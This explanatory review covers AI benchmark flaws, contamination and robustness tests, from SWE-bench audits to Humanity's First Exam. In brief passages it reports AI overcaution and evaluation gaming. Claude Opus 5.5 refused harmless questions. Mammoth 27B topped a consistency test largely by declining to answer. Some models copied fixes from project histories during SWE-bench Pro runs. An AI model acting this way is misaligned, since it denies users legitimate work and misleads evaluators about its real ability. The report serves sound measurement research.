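The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which for a while was the standard test of coding ability. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes hidden tests, including those the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500.

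In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, so it audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the total) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

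- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with any other function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Anthropic later reported 95.0% for Fable 5, which leaves 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have reproduced the original fixes from its training data or worked out the missing details from the surrounding code. Some of the flaws may have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

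OpenAI found evidence of memory in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, about the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't mention. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might remember that too, so it is hard to distinguish contamination from expertise.

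Other examples leave less doubt that models had seen the test material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini supplied the exact code change and its line numbers when given only a problem's identification number.

So all three models had seen some of the benchmark. OpenAI goes further and writes that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the test. But OpenAI doesn't say in its post what share of the problems each model remembered or estimate how many points this added.

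Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for one sign of such an advantage. They paired 100 SWE-bench Verified problems with similar bug fixes from the same projects that were not in the benchmark. They then asked two models to name the files that needed changing, without showing them the code. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the others, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval of −3 to +23. The gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 7 points and equally uncertain. Even a clear gap could have had another explanation, because the benchmark's creators chose problems with clear descriptions, which could make the right files easier to identify.

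The tests also accepted some wrong fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to fixes from the 30 best systems and rejected 19.8% of those that had originally passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

### Its successor, SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's checks had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The benchmark came out in 2025, and within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

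In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) as broken, while software engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the review flagged.

Auditors disagree about the main fault in the tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that revised 102 of the public tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow and could reject correct fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. OpenAI's reviewers found both faults. Because narrow tests lower scores and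 lenient ones raise them, we can't tell from a 30% rate of broken tasks whether a score of 80.3% is too high or too low.

Models can also find an answer during the test without having seen it in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch deletes the later history and blocks network access in its runs of that benchmark to prevent such copying.

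### Can anyone rule contamination out?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who believe machines can never have general intelligence, argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that benchmark scores are weak evidence of it because contamination "can rarely be ruled out". They base this on a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works reliably across all types of contamination and models.

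The first part of this argument is right. Yang and colleagues checked nine benchmark set-ups for leaks through training, through searches during the test, and through the harness. They could not rule out any of the three in any set-up, although they confirmed leaks in only four.

Even if nobody can rule out a leak, it may be small, and its effect depends on how many of the leaked questions the model would have solved anyway. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent. They also predict that models will fail on material absent from their training data. GSM1k is evidence against the strongest form of that prediction, because even the models that had overfitted the old test solved many of the new problems.

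Another reply is that people also learn by practising on similar problems. Students aren't usually accused of cheating for working through old exam papers, and an employer may not mind how a model learned to fix a common bug. Song and colleagues accept that doing well in exams is a real and useful skill. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a bolder version of this reply, which is that developers could train models on every common task, and it would then hardly matter how well the models handled unfamiliar ones.

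This is a good defence of practice on equivalent problems, but not of memorised answers. A student who has memorised the answer 48 can't use it when the hall has nine rows. And if a developer trains a model on thousands of MuSR-style stories and its MuSR score rises by 20 points, the model has become better at those stories, but only a different test can show whether it has become better at reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance.

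### Private and renewed tests

Keeping test questions secret makes copies and close paraphrases much less likely to enter the training data, though secrecy is rarely complete. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They believed that companies don't usually train on such material, but kept some extra problems in reserve in case they were wrong.

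Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Independent auditors could expose SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests because 731 of its tasks were public. According to *What is SWE-bench Pro*, a page from the software company Verdent, another 858 tasks are held back and their results are never published. Faults in those could go unnoticed for years. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, which is almost entirely private. FrontierMath was also not equally secret from every competitor, because OpenAI had access to it.

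Zhang and colleagues made a sensible compromise by keeping GSM1k private but promising to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently trained open models reached 95%. This lets outsiders check the questions after the test has lost most of its usefulness.

Continually renewed tests avoid some of this secrecy by replacing old questions with new ones. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, can be limited to tasks that date from after a model's training. This rules out exact copies of those tasks in the training data, but not earlier equivalents. The protection ends when a new model is trained on more recent data, so the maintainers have to keep writing or collecting questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists this upkeep as one of the method's limitations.

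Each new set of questions may also be easier or harder than the last, which makes it hard to tell progress from a change in difficulty. Maintainers can reduce this problem by running older models on every new set. If an old model's score stays the same while a new model's score rises, neither an easier test nor memorised answers can easily explain the gain.

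## Do models still answer correctly when a question is changed in ways that should not matter?

Testers can alter the questions in an existing test and compare a model's answer to each variant with its answer to the original. This avoids writing a new test, which may be easier or harder than the old one. If a model solves the original but fails the variant, its answer to the original may have depended on details that should not matter.

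### One question and three variants

The question below is shortened from one in GSM8K. The new numbers come from *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026). The other two variants are invented.

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In April Natalia sold 48 clips. In May she sold half as many. How many is that in total? | 72 |
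| New name and object | In April Tomás sold 48 badges. In May he sold half as many. How many is that in total? | 72 |
| New numbers | In April Natalia sold 30 clips. In May she sold a fifth as many. How many is that in total? | 36 |
| Irrelevant clause | In April Natalia sold 48 clips. In May she sold half as many, and 6 of those were blue. How many is that in total? | 72 |

Testers can also reword a question or, if it is multiple choice, reorder the options. Barker and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the options on MMLU shifted models' rankings by up to eight places.

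The next step is to compare the results pair by pair. Suppose a model answers 100 originals and their variants like this:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 80 | 10 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 6 |

Suppose a model's score on 100 questions falls from 90% to 84% when the questions are changed, with 10 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the changes made no difference, each of those 14 results would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would then occur about 18% of the time, so this drop could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, 100 losses and 40 gains, the drop would still be six points, but chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tries. Running the original questions twice also helps, because it shows how many results change by chance alone.

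### Why a score might drop

A drop too large for chance can still have several causes:

- **Recall of the original.** A model that has memorised the answer 72 gets the badges and the blue clips right as well. Only the new numbers expose it.
- **A harder variant.** If 48 becomes 48,376, the method is the same but the arithmetic is harder.
- **An ambiguous edit.** If 6 of the May clips were "broken" instead of blue, a careful reader might wonder whether they count as sold. Originals can be ambiguous too. In the full GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips "to 48 of her friends", and nothing says that each friend bought only one.
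- **Reasoning tied to surface form.** A model may have learned that every number in a school problem has a use, so it subtracts the blue clips and answers 66.

People also make more mistakes when a question gets longer or more confusing, so the best way to test whether a variant is harder is to give both versions to people. Scale AI did something similar when it matched its new GSM1k problems to GSM8K. None of the four 2026 experiments described below reports a human comparison.

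### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple popularized this kind of test in October 2024 with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested more than 20 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. The best models lost little accuracy. GPT-4o stayed at about 95%, and OpenAI's o1-preview went from 96% on the 100 originals to an average of 92.7% on the new versions.

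The researchers got much larger drops on a second test, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause says that five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63% on this test and o1-preview scored 77%. The score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by more than 65 points.

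There are two objections to the results on renumbered questions. First, a score of 96% on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly four points, so o1-preview's 3.3-point drop could be noise. Producing 50 versions of each template doesn't remove this error, because there is still only one set of originals. Second, the new numbers can be larger than the old ones. According to Barker and colleagues, earlier experiments suggest that much of the drop on renumbered problems comes from mistakes in arithmetic, especially with large numbers. If a model plans the solution correctly but gets a long multiplication wrong, the mistake shows a weakness in calculation rather than reasoning.

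Neither objection applies to GSM-NoOp, because the extra clause adds no arithmetic and the drops are far outside the margin of error. Ambiguity might explain a few of the failures, since someone could read the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, but it is unlikely to explain a 65-point drop. The irrelevant clauses probably did show that the 2024 models' reasoning depended on how a question was worded. The accuracy of o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, fell a little over half as much as GPT-4o's.

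### New numbers, chosen automatically

Barker and colleagues wanted to change numbers without making the sums harder, so they kept the new ones small. They also automated the process. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, first wrote each question as a formula. For Natalia's clips it is

total = *a* + *a*/*d*

where *a* is the April figure and *d* is 2, for "half as many". A program checked that the original numbers gave the reference answer, 72. GPT-OSS then proposed new numbers, such as 30 and 5, and the program calculated the new answer, 36. Finally, GPT-OSS listed the exact phrases to replace, and the program replaced them and rejected questions in which an old number remained. This last step is harder than it looks, because "half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", and a long question may mention the same quantity twice.

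The researchers started only with questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. Of these, 732 of the 1,885 from GSM8K passed all the checks, as did 1,597 of the 1,700 from MAWPS, a collection of shorter and more regular word problems.

| Model | GSM8K, all originals | GSM8K, variants | MAWPS, all originals | MAWPS, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
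| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, but they measure them from a starting score of 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all the original questions. That starting score is wrong for the other two models, which had missed nearly a fifth of GSM8K. Those models would probably have scored somewhat higher on the questions GPT-OSS solved, but 100% is unlikely. DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be between a few points and nearly 20.

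Even GPT-OSS might not repeat its perfect score on the same questions. It solved 94.3% of all the originals, and if its failures were mostly due to chance, it would miss up to 6% on a second run. Its real drop is therefore probably between 6 and 12 points.

On MAWPS, all three models did better on the variants than on the full set of originals, because the selection had removed most of the hard or faulty questions. These models can handle small changes in numbers when the question is simple. GSM8K's longer questions give models more chances to make mistakes, but they also make faulty edits more likely. The researchers checked the variants mainly by program and acknowledge that some errors may remain. They also warn that some apparent failures may be long answers that were cut off or that their software couldn't read.

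Even among small models, not all show the drop on GSM8K. In tests by Lan and colleagues, when Qwen2.5-Math could write out its working, it did just as well on questions with changed numbers as on the originals.

### New wording

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used GPT-4o to reword 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version was a paraphrase, and the other, called "indirect", described the main people or things in the question instead of naming them. For example, "the emperor who lost at Waterloo" could replace "Napoleon".

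| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The average drop on the indirect versions is 7.0 points, but the paper's breakdown by subject gives 11.5 points for the same experiment. The two tables give the same scores for the indirect versions but different scores for the originals, so at least one table contains an error. DeepSeek-R1's score is also suspicious, because guessing alone would give 25%. In another of the paper's tests, R1 filled in none of 513 missing words exactly, while every other model got at least half. The researchers attribute this to an unusual kind of memory, but their software may have failed to read R1's answers.

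If a model's result changes on 25 of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. By that standard, only Qwen3 and Llama show a clear drop. GPT-4o improved by nearly 9 points on paraphrases it wrote itself, which could be chance, or it may answer better when questions are in its own wording.

Reddy and Karmakar take the drops as evidence of memorisation and note that the largest, in law and ethics, were in areas where they had found many questions on the web. But their web search found the most contamination in science and mathematics, at 18.1%, and accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by only 5.1 points. An indirect description also makes a question harder, because the model first has to work out who the emperor was. For Qwen3 and Llama, the paraphrases are better evidence, because they should need no extra knowledge and each model's accuracy still fell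 by more than 13 points. All six models are now at least a generation old.

### A red herring in an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with harder questions and many more models than the others. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The median length is 226 words for the problems and 37 for the added passages. Akimitsu asked 38 models to answer both versions of each problem, five times with an explanation and five times without. A judge model graded 45,402 responses, and a second judge regraded 2,750 of them and agreed with the first on 97.6%.

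The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which is too little to be meaningful. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not protect the models from the red herring.

Extended reasoning might be expected to help, since a model that checks its work could notice that a passage is irrelevant. Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they produce separate reasoning before their answer:

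| Type of model | Models | Clean problems | With red herring | Drop in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability "confers no protection", because the drops in points don't differ significantly between model types. That looks too strong given the last column, which is calculated from the two accuracy columns. Models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their correct answers, while models with no reasoning mode lost almost a third. Akimitsu also says that the result doesn't show the types to be alike. All the models ran at their default settings, so the experiment doesn't test high reasoning effort. A better test would switch reasoning on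 and off in the same model.

The wrong answers were hard to spot because the models usually gave coherent reasoning for them. Among responses where Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose final answer followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Scores also fell most on problems that the models had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model's score can't fall on a problem that it never solved, and the hardest quarter had three times as many of those.

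Akimitsu has not published the problems, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but most readers also can't check whether the passages are really irrelevant. A longer and more confusing question may also be harder for anyone. The experiment had no version with 37 words of obviously unrelated text, which would have separated the effect of length from that of distraction. Still, a drop in 37 of 38 models is strong evidence that distracting text is a general problem for models at their default settings.

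### The same problems in rare programming languages

A programming problem can be changed more drastically, by requiring the solution in a different language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asks for solutions in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change it. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. Any program that can be written in Python can also be written in these languages.

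The five models were GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each received the language's documentation. In some conditions they also received solved examples, or could run a program, see the errors and revise it up to five times.

| Language | Projects tagged on GitHub | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
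| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The best score was 11.2%, or nine of 80 problems. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels in any of the rare languages. Giving models three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

*EsoLang-Bench* describes itself in its subtitle as an evaluation of "genuine reasoning", but its languages are difficult by design, as Sharma and Chopra say. The 89-point gap therefore does not prove that models know Python without understanding programming. A good Python programmer who had just read the Brainfuck manual would also struggle to write a sorting program in it. The figures in the table suggest that difficulty matters as well as rarity. If rarity alone explained the scores, models should do best in Brainfuck, but they did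 better in Befunge-98, which has about one twenty-fourth as many projects.

In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were not valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its programs often ran but did the wrong thing. The researchers found that it usually recognised roughly which algorithm it needed but made mistakes in translating it, such as moving one memory cell too far. So the model could often plan a solution, but it couldn't reliably apply rules it had just read. This limits its ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but it is a different weakness from being thrown by an irrelevant detail.

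It is unclear whether stronger models have closed these gaps. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after all four experiments, and the experiments gave mixed results on whether better models are more robust. The best model lost the least on renumbered GSM8K questions, and the most accurate model on the economics exam, Qwen3.7 Max, was among the least affected by the red herring. But the two best models had the largest drops on the reworded MMLU questions.

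### AA-Symmetry

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* includes groups of questions that are close variants of each other, and some commercial testers now measure consistency routinely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced AA-Symmetry, which has 120 questions and 440 variations. The variations reorder the options, swap their labels or negate a yes/no question. The test is part of an index for "decision models", cheap, fast models that choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. A company might use one to send a customer's complaint to the right department.

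A question scores zero if the model's preferred option changes between any two forms. Otherwise, the score depends on how much the probability of that option moves. With *p* for the probability and *K* for the number of options, Artificial Analysis first calculates how far each *p* is above chance:

*q* = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

score = 1 − (highest *q* − lowest *q*)

Suppose a model answers yes with 95% confidence, and with 80% confidence when the tester reverses the options. Because there are two options, *q* is 0.9 for the original order and 0.6 for the reversed order, and the question scores 0.7. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

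Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (December 7, 2026) reports the latest results. Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 leads AA-Symmetry with 92, up from 81 for the previous version. Bison 31B has 89. A changed answer scores zero, so a score of 92 means that Snap's preferred option changed on at most 8% of the questions.

However, a model can be consistent without being right. Mammoth 27B led the first version of the test with a score of 96 and kept the same answer on 99% of questions, though those scores are not comparable with the current ones. Artificial Analysis explained that it did this largely by declining to answer, with high confidence, however the question was asked. Snap 1.3 also declines to answer more often than it used to. It attempts 22% of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, down from 50%, so part of its gain on AA-Symmetry may have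 the same cause. The share of questions that a model gets right in every form would be a more useful figure.

Answers to negated questions are also hard to interpret. A model with a settled view should answer no to "do you oppose this?" if it answered yes to "do you approve of this?". Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that models often break this rule, but that flipping the question alone doesn't reveal why. A model that says yes both times may have no settled view, or it may favour the word "yes" or whichever answer is listed first. To tell these causes apart, a tester has to vary the order and wording of the answer options separately from the question.

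## Why do models with top scores still fail simple questions?

Most experiments with variants start from questions in existing tests, but some researchers have looked for questions so simple that any failure by a leading model would be surprising. In 2024 they found many that leading models failed. The best models now fail far fewer of them, and most of the remaining mistakes come from misreading pictures.

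### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina et al., June 2024) reported that most leading models at the time usually got this kind of question wrong.

The researchers wrote four versions of the question that differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters, and asked each model each version at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most other models scored below 20%, and Cohere's Command R+ never gave a correct answer. Changing the numbers also affected accuracy far more than it should have. GPT-4 almost always failed with four sisters and one brother, and almost always succeeded with one sister and four brothers.

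The typical mistake was to leave Alice out when counting her brother's sisters. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answer correctly states that Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but then concludes that he has as many sisters as she does. The answer also includes a claim that the logic was double-checked.

To find the cause of the errors, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer. Most models, including Command R+, answered correctly nearly every time. So the models could identify Alice as a girl and add one to four. They failed only when they had to count her brother's sisters. A majority vote would not have helped, because the most common answer to the harder versions was wrong.

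The researchers' main complaint was that benchmark scores had not predicted these failures, since many of the failing models scored high on MMLU and similar tests. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored only modestly lower than GPT-4o on MMLU (82% against 88.7%), but on three problems of the Alice type it averaged below 10%, while GPT-4o averaged above 30%. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that leaked test questions had inflated the benchmark scores.

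The researchers are right that a high MMLU score did not guarantee simple reasoning. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so a model could score well on it and still fail the Alice problems even if no test questions had leaked into its training data. The Alice problems also share one trap, and the researchers name the small variety of problems as a key limitation. Such similar problems are a narrow basis for the "complete reasoning breakdown" in the paper's subtitle. The peer-reviewed version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), has a more careful title that fits the evidence better.

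Soon after the problem became public, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved three of the four versions every time. Sonnet did much worse on a closely related problem, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother and the question is about Alice's brothers. To see how this could happen, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the problem with Bob. Sonnet may have learned the published question in the same way, though only Anthropic could confirm that.

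Models that reason at length before answering did better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the original problem, and a harder one about cousins, almost every time. On a more convoluted problem about circles of colleagues, its success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80%, depending on the numbers used in the problem. The smaller o3-mini ranged from under 10% to over 90%. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found the same pattern in mid-sized open reasoning models, which easily beat the largest older models but still did unevenly across versions of the same problem. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would do.

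### Riddles with the trick removed

Models can also fail a simple question because it looks like a famous one. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the last word to Monday, so there is nothing to solve, since three days after Friday is Monday. A model that still brings up the horse's name has recognised the riddle but missed the change.

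The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and ran each question ten times on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recruited 100 people at Princeton University, who each answered three original riddles and three altered ones.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both kinds of question, the models scored 67.9% and the people 65.8%. These averages are close, but they don't show how the models and people differed on each kind.

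In 90.8% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Memory seems to be part of the reason. When researchers showed models the first 40% of each original riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general difficulty with word puzzles would not explain both effects.

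The comparison with people is less fair for the original riddles, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but applied no such filter to models. Some altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which invites the reader to look for a trick, but the people who read the same words usually weren't fooled.

The models also answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for current models at high effort. But when Kelly and colleagues ran their models at high effort, 8% of the wrong answers still came from this kind of mistake or from accepting a false premise.

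### Humanity's First Exam

That figure comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, the most thorough test of simple questions so far. Kelly and colleagues at Google started with failures that people had shared on social media after new models came out, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. For one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

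The questions come in families of four, each with a first version and three variants that require the same skill. The final benchmark has 136 families, or 544 questions, 58% of which include an image. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without giving them tools such as web search or code.

They report the usual pass@1, but their main measure is stricter. Each family has four questions, and each question gets six attempts. The measure draws four attempts per question and counts the family as correct only if all 16 are correct, which extends pass^4 from one question to four. The table compares this result with the one expected from pass@1 if every attempt had the same independent chance of failing.

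| Model | One attempt correct | All 16 correct, if independent | All 16 correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

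The first five models are the top five of the 18, and their average on the strict measure is 85.8%.

Some of the Claude failures are refusals or cut-off answers rather than reasoning errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its attempts, even though the questions are harmless. Counting its refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### How small error rates add up

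If errors were independent, a model with a 2.2% error rate would have a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of 16 successes in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because its failures cluster on a few questions. It failed about 73 of its 3,264 attempts, and its published scores imply that about 66 of those failures came from 11 questions, which it got wrong all six times. Those 11 questions can make it fail at most 11 of the 136 families. If the 73 failures had fallen on 73 different questions, it would have failed far more families, and its strict score would have been close to 70%.

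The 12 best models each solved at least one question in nearly every family. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when models fail, they usually have the underlying ability but don't use it consistently. This is often true of the weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, gets 68.7% of questions right with one attempt and 83.6% with the best of four, so it often fails questions it can solve.

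The conclusion is doubtful for GPT-6.2 Astra, because allowing four attempts raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it apparently can't answer a few questions at all. Reading three pictures correctly doesn't show that it can read the fourth. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model always failed, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

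Different companies' models also tend to fail the same question in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts. The other three questions together accounted for 11. The researchers had checked this family by hand for ambiguity and wrong reference answers. The variant is probably harder for models than the other three questions, even though all four were meant to be equally difficult.

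The strict measure also makes differences between models look much larger. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts must be correct. Most of that increase comes from errors compounding over repeated attempts, and the two measures rank the models in almost the same order. The strict measure is still useful because it shows how a small error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right.

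### Mistakes in seeing

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the 5,552 wrong answers by cause, reading one failed response for each combination of model and question. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Both judges are among the models tested, so the share of errors assigned to each cause is approximate.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a common source of errors.

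On average, a question with an image produced at least twice as many wrong answers as one without. Because this is an average per question, the difference isn't due to images appearing in 58% of the questions.

The 73% figure mostly reflects the weaker models, which make most of the mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna produced a third of the wrong answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra produced about 1%. Astra's strict scores are 90% on vision, 90% on spatial questions and 89% on reasoning and language. The last score is based on only 18 families, so poor results on two of them are enough to explain it. Mathematics and symbol handling, at 98%, is the only area where Astra is clearly stronger than in vision.

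Extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. The table gives two models' strict scores at low effort and at the highest effort the researchers tested.

| Type of question | Gemini 4 Carbon, low → high | GPT-6.2 Astra, low → extra high |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1% → 97.5% | 57.2% → 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% → 83.7% | 88.9% → 88.9% |
| Spatial | 67.9% → 73.1% | 72.3% → 90.1% |
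| Vision | 66.8% → 69.9% | 83.7% → 90.2% |

Across all 18 models, higher effort raised the strict score by 28.5 points on questions with awkward constraints, such as a ban on certain words, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. A model that writes out its work can check a word letter by letter and catch a mistake, but if it has misread a picture, writing more probably just repeats the error.

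Users also see more of these failures at lower effort settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall strict score is 92.4% at the highest setting but 74.3% at low effort. A company that publishes its best score across effort levels is therefore describing a more reliable product than many people use.

### How simple are the questions?

These error rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it. They applied the same rule to every variant. Most of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers collected the questions, so the selection did not target them directly. But the questions come from areas where models are known to be weak. A model that fails 2% of them may fail far fewer of the simple questions people normally ask.

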